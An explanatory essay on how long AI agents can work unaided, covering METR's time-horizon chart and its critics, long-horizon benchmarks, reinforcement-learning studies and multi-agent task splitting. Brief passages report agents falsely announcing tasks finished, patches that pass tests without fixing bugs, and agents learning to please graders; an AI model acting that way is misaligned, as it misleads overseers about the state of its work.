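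METR already conceded most of this in its paper, so the dispute is about emphasis. The 30% is also hard to interpret on its own, because messy tasks may also be long and the study covered models only up to early 2025. According to OpenAI's figures, success on messier work has risen a good deal since then.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. He traced 35 of the 46 task families METR took from HCAST, its main source of tasks. Solutions were public for 11 of them, and the tasks themselves were public for another 10. Memorised answers could have raised some scores, but they can't account for much of the progress at OpenAI, where the tasks come from researchers' current work and have no existing solutions.

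His harshest criticism is of how METR measured the time humans take on each task. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It paid them 50 to 100 dollars an hour, so the longer they took, the more they earned. If they dawdled, METR would overestimate both the length of the tasks and the agents' horizons.

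The pay scheme may have lengthened some times, but its bonuses gave the best testers a reason to hurry. By Witkin's own account, a tester who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of the full rate times the average. At 75 dollars an hour and an average of four hours, someone who finished first in three hours would earn 675 dollars. If the same person stretched the job to six hours and lost the speed bonus, the total would fall to 600. Slower testers with no hope of winning that bonus would still gain 75 dollars for every extra hour.

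Recruiting from METR's own network probably has the opposite effect. If the testers were better than typical engineers, tasks would look too short, and so would agents' horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes claims only about someone who knows the field and is new to the task, not about the average software engineer, but readers of the chart could easily miss that qualification. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises how METR built its problems but complains that METR's blog and tweets were less careful than the technical paper.

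Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, returned to the chart in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. His main objections, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, were that the chart's headline figure counts an agent as able to do tasks it fails half the time, and that the chart covers only software.

The 50% success bar is arbitrary, as Marcus says. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar pace, but none for 95% or 99%. Marcus also pointed out that Mythos, which was said to have "broken" the chart by doing nearly all the tasks, had done so only at the 50% bar. It still failed plenty of tasks too often to meet the 80% bar.

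How much the success rate matters depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with chance p, and it takes c hours to find out whether it has. If failed work is worthless, trying the agent first costs c + (1 − p)T on average, so it saves time whenever

c < pT

For an agent to be worth using on a three-hour job at OpenAI's March rate of 23%, checking its work had to take less than 41 minutes. At October's 46%, checking could take up to 83 minutes. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using if its user can check the work quickly. One reader of Marcus's essay made the same distinction between researchers, who keep the good results and throw the rest away, and companies that send an agent's work straight to customers. The reader said 50% would be a disaster for such a company, which would need 95% to 99.9%.

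METR expects horizons to be very different in other fields. Progress outside software might also be slower if Marcus is right, because he thinks much of the recent gain came from tools around the model, such as programs that run code or verify results. He thinks these tools work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, so lawyers and event planners would benefit much less than programmers and mathematicians. The low rates for inference code show that the benefit is uneven even within computing.

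### Code that passes the tests

Programs are hard to check because they can pass their tests and still be bad work. METR studied this on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and are graded by automated tests. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some broke the project's conventions, some broke unrelated code, and others didn't really fix the bug.

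Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so the half they reject isn't all due to AI. But rejecting half has a large effect on a horizon. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour 50% horizon when judged by tests, and maintainers would accept half of its passing work at every length. It then produces acceptable work on 25% of 12-hour tasks. On the shortest tasks, where it passes the tests almost every time, it produces acceptable work just under 50% of the time. So it has no 50% horizon, though its success rate has only halved. Large ratios between horizons, like Naam's, can come from much smaller differences in success rates.

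In practice, a maintainer who rejects a change usually explains why, and the agent can try again. An agent that can follow such comments would recover some of the lost half. Complaints about style are probably easy to act on. If the change never fixed the bug, the agent has to start over, which is harder because its tests wrongly indicated that the bug was fixed.

Models did worse still on work that is mostly judgement. In METR's November 2026 update, its staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful. METR's staff design such tests themselves, so they are well placed to judge, though another group might have been more lenient. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at choosing promising ideas and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them, who works on the early stage of training, was not at all confident that this would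 last. METR's result can't show whether it will, because a test on which no model produces anything useful can't measure whether models are getting closer to doing so.

### Long jobs at a terminal

The tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench fall between METR's tidy tasks and a company's real ones. An agent works for a long time in a text window where it can run commands, edit files and inspect the results. The original version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), had 46 tasks, including repeating published experiments, building software and playing games, each with a 90-minute limit. The 17 agents tested ran for an average of 88.9 minutes and used 9.8 million tokens per task, so most were still working when time ran out. The researchers concluded that agents often got individual steps right but couldn't keep making progress, check whether they had finished, or finish in time.

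Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, raised the limit to three hours, repaired faulty tasks and added 31 more. Their grader gives partial credit between 0 and 1, and they count a task as solved at 0.95 or above. In October 2026 the best results among 15 models were:

| Model | Tasks solved, of 77 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 41.6% |
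| Kimi K3 | 17 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | 19.5% |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | 19.5% |

Neither Claude Fable nor Claude Mythos was among the 15, so Anthropic's best agents might have done better.

Most of Astra's successes came from one kind of task. In 30 of the tasks, agents were shown how a hidden program behaved in six situations, for example how it simulated the acoustics of a room, and had to write a program that behaved the same way. The grader then tested their program on three situations they hadn't seen. Astra solved 24 of these 30 tasks, but only 13 of the other 47, which included finding and repairing faults in broken data analyses.

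This is probably because an agent doing a reconstruction task can run its program, compare the output with the six examples and keep correcting the program until they match. But an agent repairing an analysis may get a plausible table of numbers whether or not it has found the fault. Eight of the nine tasks on which no model scored above 0.2 were audit-and-repair tasks of this kind.

More time would have done little for Astra. Of the 36 tasks it finished at a half-hourly check, it solved 34 within the first hour, and over the next two hours its average score on the 47 harder tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.56. Slower models gained more, and 42% of all solved tasks came after the first hour. Li and colleagues also found that the fastest models often announced that they had finished long before they had. The test software checked each announcement and sent the model back to work if the task wasn't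 finished. Most workplaces have no such check, so a model that stops too early would do worse there than it did in these tests.

Scores also depend on whether graders give partial credit. On the reconstruction tasks, the models averaged 0.65 when the grader rewarded progress but 0.22 when it counted only complete success. OpenAI's low rates of unaided success could likewise leave out a lot of nearly finished work. The value of that work depends on whether a person can finish it without starting again.

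### Is the growth slower too?

OpenAI's figures suggest that the answer depends on how reliable the agent has to be. The curves through its two brackets give different doubling times at different success rates:

| Success rate | Length in March | Length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

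At a 50% success rate, the pace is close to METR's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, and somewhat slower than its estimate of about three months since 2024. At 80% there is hardly any growth, which agrees with Naam's finding for June to October. Someone who only needs a good first attempt would have seen agents improve about as fast in real research as in tests, but would have noticed little change if they needed the work to be right four times out of five.

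The bottom row is the least certain, because it extends the curves to tasks about a tenth as long as the shortest in OpenAI's brackets. It also depends heavily on whether some tasks are impossible. If the invented fifth of tasks is impossible in both months, the 80% horizon goes from 19 minutes to 44, and doubles in six months instead of nineteen. An agent that already completes nearly all the short tasks that are possible can't improve much on them, so its 80% horizon will seem to have stalled even if it is getting better at every task that is possible.

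A fixed set of tasks avoids the problem of a changing mix, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench provides a little evidence from one. GPT-6 Astra, released a few months after GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 24 of the reconstruction tasks to Sol's 18, but 13 of the other 47 tasks to Sol's 14. We would expect this pattern if agents improve faster where they get good feedback. However, the comparison covers only two models, with one scored attempt at each task, and a single lucky run by Astra would erase the difference on the other 47.

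The share of Google's pull requests that agents handled alone grew 1.6-fold in five months, a rate that would double it in seven or eight months. This share doesn't measure task length and can't keep doubling for long, but it has at least grown at a roughly similar rate. None of these figures shows progress in real work stopping, and none covers more than seven months.

OpenAI could settle much of this itself. It could keep a sample of the tasks its researchers assigned in March and give them to each new model, so that the mix of tasks would stay the same. If it also had people attempt some of them, it would know how many were impossible.

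## Can training on short tasks produce agents that manage long ones?

Developers improve agents by having them practise, but practising on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and it is hard to tell from a failed attempt what went wrong. Training would be much easier if agents could practise on short tasks and then manage long ones. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether they can.

Much of this practice is reinforcement learning. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and gives it a task with a checkable result, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. The model makes perhaps 16 attempts, choosing its actions partly at random so that the attempts differ. A program scores each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training software subtracts the average from each score. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so the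 software makes every action in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every action in the failed ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. It then repeats this on thousands of other tasks.

Nobody has to demonstrate the right actions, but the method needs both successes and failures. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

### What length does to practice

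Suppose an agent picks the right action 80% of the time and can't undo a mistake. The table shows how often it succeeds by chance and how many steps of practice it needs, on average, for one success if every attempt runs to its full length.

| Steps in the task | Chance of success | Practice steps per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 93 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1,700 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 3.5 million |

On the 10-step task, 84% of batches of 16 attempts contain at least one success. On the 50-step task, about one in 4,400 does, and the computing spent on the others is wasted.

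A score is also less informative when the task is longer. If an agent makes 49 sound moves and one that ruins the attempt, the training software discourages all 50. Sound moves appear more often in successful attempts, so these errors average out over many attempts, but the software needs more attempts to tell good actions from bad among 50 than among 5. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of the problem, warns against assuming that length always adds the same amount of noise, because the noise also depends on how the actions relate to one another. It cites an experiment in which agents scored only at the end resorted to repeating a few safe actions.

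*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters in a small experiment on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, and gave credit only for finished puzzles. The researchers shifted the model's parameters slightly in different directions and recorded how the success rate changed. On longer puzzles, success rates were lower and differed less from one direction to another, so they gave less information about which way to adjust the parameters.

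Longer attempts also take more computing and time. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) pointed out that an agent learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months for a single attempt, so the length of the tasks it managed could hardly double every two months. The commenter also expected each doubling to be easier than the last in some ways, and did not say which effect would be larger.

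### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Ajeya Cotra put this problem at the centre of a forecast long before agents worked. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the estimates based on neural networks, she used the formula

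training computation = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs in a second of thinking at human speed, and K·P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience go into one data point. A model that predicts the next word gets a data point from every word. A model that runs a company and learns only whether the company survived the year gets one data point a year, so by this formula it needs about 32 million times as much computation as a model that gets one every second.

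Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her median estimate ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H. The case for a long H was that a transformative model might need abilities that evolution had shaped over generations lasting many years. But she also expected models trained over short horizons to be useful. She guessed that they could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of valuable human work, including routine coding, customer service and research assistance. She argued that a customer-service model would spend much of its training learning to write sensible English, which it can learn a word at a time.

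Later progress fits the short end of Cotra's range, at least in software. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, even though no company is known to have trained a model on tasks that last a year. Models learned most of what they know by predicting words, then practised on much shorter tasks. This doesn't show that the same training will produce an agent that can run a project for several years, which is the case that worried her.

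Her forecast was also too cautious for a reason unrelated to task length. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware.

### The same puzzle at different lengths

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is difficult to tell how much of an agent's trouble comes from length. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that differ only in length for *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML. Sudoku suits this because a grid with more empty cells needs more moves under the same rules. The researchers also used web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B,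 which is small, with 1.7 billion parameters. The research-paper catalogue labindex lists further checks on a 4-billion-parameter model, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Puzzle length alone destabilised training. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, the model improved steadily when trained on the shorter puzzles, but training on the longer ones suddenly collapsed.

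Kim and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One was to let the model merge several actions into one, for example by filling in a few cells per turn. The other was to divide the goal into subgoals that the software could score separately, such as completing one of the nine small squares. Merging worked better when the model chose how many cells to fill.

Merging turns doesn't help if the model's accuracy per cell stays the same. A model that fills each of 40 cells correctly 98% of the time completes 45% of puzzles, whether it takes 40 turns or 10. Merging helps only if the model is more accurate when it fills several cells together, or if it learns faster when a score covers 10 decisions instead of 40. The study's emphasis on stable training suggests the second explanation, but a model that takes fewer turns also has a shorter record to read, which could make it more accurate.

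Models that had practised in this way also did better on puzzles longer than any they had trained on. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve grids with 45. This is encouraging but less dramatic than it sounds, because a model that solves 90% of 30-cell puzzles would solve about 85% of 45-cell puzzles if its error rate per cell stayed the same.

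The training did not carry over to puzzles that required a technique the model had never practised. Long real-world tasks usually involve new kinds of problems as well as more steps, so success at longer Sudoku puzzles is weak evidence that an agent could manage such tasks.

### Chaining short problems together

Most available training problems are short, so in *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long ones by chaining short ones together. They took school-level word problems, used each answer as a number in the next, and scored the model only on the last answer. In one chain, a babysitter earns 10 dollars, a wallet costs ten times that, and a girl saving for it still needs 5 dollars. That 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter a boy writes, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year.

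The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this rising curriculum with other ways of spending the same amount of computing:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 35% | 20% | 4% |
| Single problems only | 87% | 37% | 21% | 4% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 43% | 20% | 1% |
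| Random mix of lengths | 83% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Rising curriculum | 86% | 59% | 36% | 10% |

Training only on single problems improved the model on those but hardly changed its results on chains of problems. Training only on the longest chains mostly failed too, presumably because the model so rarely solved one. Training on gradually longer chains worked because each stage prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of three, it could solve 16% of chains of four, up from 7%, which gave it enough successes to learn from.

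A model that solved 83% of single problems solved only 35% of pairs. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of pairs, and practice on single problems did not close the gap. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long problems need skills of their own, such as keeping track of earlier results. They also prove that the number of attempts needed per training update grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly on long chains, but only in proportion to length with a curriculum. For the proof, they assume that each greater length needs skills of its own, which practice at shorter lengths does not teach, and that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

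The gains were real but small in absolute terms. After the full curriculum, the model solved 86% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 47% of five-problem chains, but it completed only 10%. The chain length it could complete half the time, estimated by interpolation, rose from about 1.7 problems to 2.4.

Some of the improvement carried over to tasks other than the chains. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, and from 23% to 47% on a set of logic problems. It fell slightly on geometry puzzles and a simulation game.

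Another team got a similar result in *R-Horizon* (2025) by training models on existing problems joined into longer ones. The models also became better at budgeting their reasoning. *KLong* (2026) is closer to the question of long tasks because it trained an agent, first on long runs cut into pieces and then with progressively longer time limits. The agent substantially outperformed strong competitors on extremely long tasks and also did well on other coding tasks.

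The step limit used in training also shapes an agent's habits. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents trained with a limit of five steps learned fast at first, then got worse, and often stopped too early even when they had time left. Agents trained with longer limits learned more slowly and behaved more randomly. The longer limits helped on a complicated website-management system but made little difference on a simple discussion site. The researchers again raised the limit as training progressed. Practice on runs that are too long causes the opposite problem, as with the terminal agents that kept going after they had a working script.

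### Why larger models alone did not help

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested on simulated robots whether a bigger model and more data could make all this unnecessary. The four tasks included steering a humanoid through a giant maze and moving eight cubes into place. The robots learned from recordings of earlier behaviour, and the largest set held a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount.

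All four standard methods failed completely at the task with eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger helped somewhat on some other tasks but not on this one, and it sometimes lowered performance. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects, so the recordings were good enough.

Park and colleagues trace part of the problem to how many of these methods learn a state's distance from the goal. The methods train each estimate on their own estimate for the next state, so errors accumulate. If every estimate adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the estimate for a state 512 steps from the goal is off by about 51. A method that compares states 64 steps apart needs only 8 estimates to cover that distance, so it is off by 0.8. In a test on a simulated combination lock, the 64-step version made much smaller errors than the one-step version. Enlarging the one-step version's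 network hardly helped, since a larger network can match its targets more closely but can't correct errors in them.

The methods that shortened the problem did much better. One of them first picks a subgoal and then learns how to reach it. A version of it was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language-model agents. Motwani and colleagues score whole attempts, so their training has no chain of estimates in which errors can accumulate. The robots also learned from fixed recordings, while an agent can keep trying new things. But Park and colleagues give a second reason that may apply more widely: the right first move towards a distant goal depends on the whole route.

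*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that programs that learned by imitation became worse at reaching nearby goals when they trained on more distant ones. Distance alone could not explain the losses, and the researchers suspect they depend on how much an action and its goal reveal about each other. For example, someone's first step out of the front door fits almost any destination, so it teaches little about how to reach a particular one.

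### Skills tied to the training setting

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of short training that failed to carry over to longer tasks, and they partly explain the failure. Each task was a chain of operations on tables, such as filtering or sorting rows, and at each step the agent chose between two suggested actions. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model by showing it the correct action at each step of four-step chains, so it did not have to work out which actions led to success. It then completed 20 of 20 new chains with four steps, 5 of 20 with eight steps, and none of 20 with sixteen.

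The researchers then showed the model the contents of only the tables needed for the next correct action, instead of every table made so far. The same model now completed all 20 eight-step chains and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. It had learned how to do a step, but made mistakes when it could also see tables that no longer mattered. Showing only the relevant tables also gives the model a hint, since choosing them requires knowing the right action. When the researchers gave the hint in words and left all the tables visible, the model improved but did not do as well as it had with only the relevant ones.

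Models trained on sixteen-step chains with the reduced view also failed when they were shown every table. In each of three training runs, they completed 50 of 50 new chains in the reduced view and none of 50 in the full view. In a separate test based on simulated science experiments, training with a reduced view helped under both views, so the effect depends on the task. Larger models seem less affected. A model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step chains in the full view without this training, though it differs from the small model in more than size.

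On this evidence, training on short tasks can produce agents that manage long ones if the later steps resemble the earlier ones. It fails when each step of a longer task comes with information the agent has not learned to ignore.

### Why easily checked work improves first

All these training methods need a score. *The Horizon Gap* finds that as tasks get longer, developers are moving from a single score at the end towards scoring separate steps. Scoring steps is easy in programming, where each function can have its own tests. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel overnight and see which ones worked.

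An agent that plans the launch of a new drink is hard to score. Sales figures arrive a year later, and they depend on the weather and a rival's prices as well as the agent's plan. A developer can't launch a thousand drinks to get a thousand scored attempts. An expert or another AI model could grade the plan instead, but then the agent learns to write plans that the grader likes, and the grader may share the agent's blind spots.

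The gap could become very large. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The forecast for 90% success was only hours or days.

One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* doubted that the true horizon was so long and thought a few days or a week might be a fairer figure. People searching for security flaws, for example, can look in different places and then concentrate on the best leads. Under METR's rule, work that divides so easily isn't one long task. If the commenter is right, part of the apparent progress on long tasks is progress on collections of shorter ones.

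Agents can still improve at work with slow or unclear feedback if abilities learned elsewhere carry over. Motwani and colleagues' training on arithmetic problems improved performance in logic but worsened it in geometry. Agents' weakness on tests of judgement also suggests that carry-over is uneven. Where feedback is slow or unclear, the length of task agents can manage will probably depend more on carry-over than on direct practice.

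### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks this approach shows that models lack the ability to learn on the job. If they could soon do so, he argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, training them in advance would be pointless, and if they can't, AI that can do most jobs is not close. He compares this to robotics. People need very little practice to operate today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, and the missing part is a program that learns as quickly as people do.

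His own experience supported this. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten on these short, self-contained language tasks. Training on longer tasks would not obviously have improved their performance.

Patel concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once, so his argument depends on the local judgements that most jobs are full of, like the biologist's reading of slides.

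One reply is that companies only need to train an AI researcher, and that a million copies of it will then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would succeed where people have failed for decades. He added that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so companies' spending on such training suggests they don't expect this route to work soon.

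The evidence since then is mixed. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, twice the share they finished in March, so training on checkable tasks has made them better at research than his argument would suggest. But OpenAI's researchers still judge themselves better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, and developing a new way of learning would have to begin with such a choice.

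Nie and colleagues' result is closer to Patel's example of the biologist. The model was perfect with one view of the tables and useless with another, like a slide-reader trained in one laboratory and sent to the next. But it was tiny by current standards, and larger models adapt better. The small additions to a model's parameters that reduced repeated mistakes are also an early form of learning on the job.

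Patel expects this sort of learning to bring diminishing returns. He argues that the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot from their work and could pool it, but the millionth would rarely encounter something the others had missed. That is plausible for knowledge that many clients share. Pooling helps much less with a factory's faulty sensor, because only the copy working in that factory will come across it.

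## Can a long task be split among agents that only manage short ones?

Even if training never produces an agent that can do a month's work alone, a team of agents might do it together, just as engineers build an aircraft by each doing a small part. If an agent can manage tasks that take a person eight hours, a coordinating program could split a longer project into eight-hour pieces, assign them to agents and combine the results, which would remove the limit on length.

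A reader of Redwood Research's blog made much the same argument, guessing that most tasks would break into eight-hour pieces. The reader expected the time horizon on well-specified tasks to "just go vertical" at some point. In 2023, Mowshowitz made the more modest claim that agents might move up from one size of sub-task to the next.

The argument assumes that someone can identify the pieces, that mistakes in them won't accumulate, and that the results will fit together. Researchers have made the most progress on keeping mistakes from accumulating.

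### How a team of agents works

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple team that the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini ran in early 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked at once on a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy began a session with no memory of earlier ones, picked a problem, added its changes to the shared code and stopped. The scaffold then started a fresh session.

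The agents used written notes to pass information from one session to the next. They kept progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had failed. An agent claimed a problem by writing a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the software that stores the code made the later one choose again.

Many such systems also have a planner, an agent or program that divides the goal into pieces and decides their order. Carlini didn't use one, and each agent took the "next most obvious" problem. This probably worked because the project had hundreds of separate tests, so the list of failing tests could serve as a plan.

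He put most of his effort into those tests, since Claude would solve whatever problem they defined, even if it was the wrong one. They had to print only a few lines, because useless output would fill the text the model reads. They also needed a quick version that ran a 1% or 10% sample, because Claude can't tell the time and would otherwise spend hours running tests.

### What a fresh start costs

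A single agent becomes less reliable as its record of the task grows. A new agent can take over with a short record, but it has only what its predecessor wrote down. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, treat the choice between continuing and handing over as a trade-off between lost reliability and lost information.

Their running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps. An agent that keeps going fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handover to a new agent costs about 2% of the remaining chance of success. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them. With a new agent every five transactions, they give the following chances of a perfect ledger:

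| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Splitting the work among several agents helps a lot on the long ledger but makes little difference on the short one. The team still fails more often as the ledger grows, because fresh agents also make mistakes, and those mistakes compound.

Anchan and Sen then measured both losses for one model on a real ledger task and predicted that splitting would start to help at about 10 transactions. They tested ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the split team did better each time, with a success rate within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The predictions were good for such a simple method, though they cover a single task.

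Theorists disagree about teams because real agents don't use a long text as well as a short one. Some theorists have proved that, with the same information and computing, a single agent does at least as well as a team that passes summaries, since a summary can't contain more than the original. But the proof assumes that an agent uses texts of any length equally well.

The result also depends on who splits the task. Anchan and Sen cite tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six systems that organise teams of agents automatically nearly always did worse than the much cheaper method of asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. The automatic systems failed one task with a lot of text, but an expert's division of the work raised GPT-5's score on it from 57 to 96.5.

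### Correcting mistakes by voting

Splitting a task into small steps makes it practical to repeat each step and compare the answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ask a model for the same step until one answer leads by k votes. Each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer.

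Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swap every vote, and the result is an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1−p))^k, because it has k more right votes than wrong ones. The same factor applies to every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the vote picks the right answer. Written as a probability, this is

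P = p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

A task of s steps then succeeds with chance P^s. At p = 0.99 the odds are 99^k to 1:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong decision | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically none | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If each step is repeated until one answer leads by three votes, the agent has an even chance of finishing about 670,000 steps, for roughly three times the computing per step. Requiring a lead of one more vote multiplies that length by 99, so the computing needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

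However, the pieces have to be very small, because two copies can agree on a correct answer only if both get the whole piece right. At 99% accuracy per step, a copy gets a 100-step piece entirely right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step piece about once in 23,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the size of the piece. So their method does little for the eight-hour pieces in the original argument, unless there is another way to recognise a good result when the copies differ in the details.

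For voting to work, the right answer must also be the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, accepting the first answer to lead by four votes lowers its success rate on that step to 16%.

Errors that all the copies share are just as damaging. In Anchan and Sen's example, some errors strike every copy at once, and no number of votes removes them. If a model errs on 1% of steps and only one in a thousand of those errors is shared, a million-step task would still meet about ten shared errors and would almost never succeed. Shared errors may be why taking the majority answer barely helped the smaller models in the running-total experiment.

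### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Leading models of 2025 usually managed five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks. The researchers tested their method with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

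In each call, the model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next call. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. On single moves, small models of this type were about as accurate as more advanced reasoning models, and this one was much cheaper to run a million times.

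The system accepted an answer only once it led by three votes, and it discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign of confusion, and the error rate rose from around one in a thousand for short answers to close to one in ten for very long ones. The system made all the moves correctly.

The errors were almost independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. But one move in the full run took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers they published for it, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but the run would have failed if most copies had misread the list on even one step.

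The models in the experiment also did not have to work out the steps themselves, because the instructions gave them a strategy that reduced every move to a simple rule. A short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not make one.

In a preliminary test of planning, the researchers had agents propose ways to break up a multiplication and vote on the proposals. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be broken down this way.

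### Tasks that resist splitting

Much long work consists of short jobs that can be done separately. METR gives the example of solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. It also includes searching ten million words for a few facts, since a manager could give each searcher a different part. Agents that manage only short tasks can already do any amount of such work.

METR's contrasting case is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Suppose an online shop is slow. An engineer has it store copies of its pages, which makes it fast, but now some customers see yesterday's prices. The engineer then makes the shop discard the copies whenever a price changes, and it crashes on the first day of a sale, when every price changes. A planner could not have listed these pieces at the start, because the third problem did not exist until the engineer had solved the second.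 A newcomer assigned to fix the crash might well remove the stored copies, making the shop slow again. Notes prevent this only if an earlier worker wrote down why the copies were there.

A job made up of short tasks can also require long training. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, METR's founder Beth Barnes says that if a new employee needs a month of training before working independently, the job's true horizon is a month, however quickly a trained person does each task. If a coordinator splits such a job into eight-hour pieces, each agent starts its piece without that training.

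Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* raises a similar objection, based on its author's experience helping to lead two software projects, one that took about one person-year and another that took about a hundred. It argues that people who expect agents to leap from one-month tasks to projects of any size underrate the work of managing a large project. METR adds that most human work that lasts for months needs collaboration.

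The commenter who doubted the Redwood Research forecast about easily checked software proposed a measure that takes splitting into account. It assumes an unlimited supply of people, each working on a project for only T hours before a stranger takes over. The measure is the smallest T at which they could still finish. For copying an existing program that comes with tests, T might be a few days even if one person would need a year. For the factory engineer's job, it might be many months.

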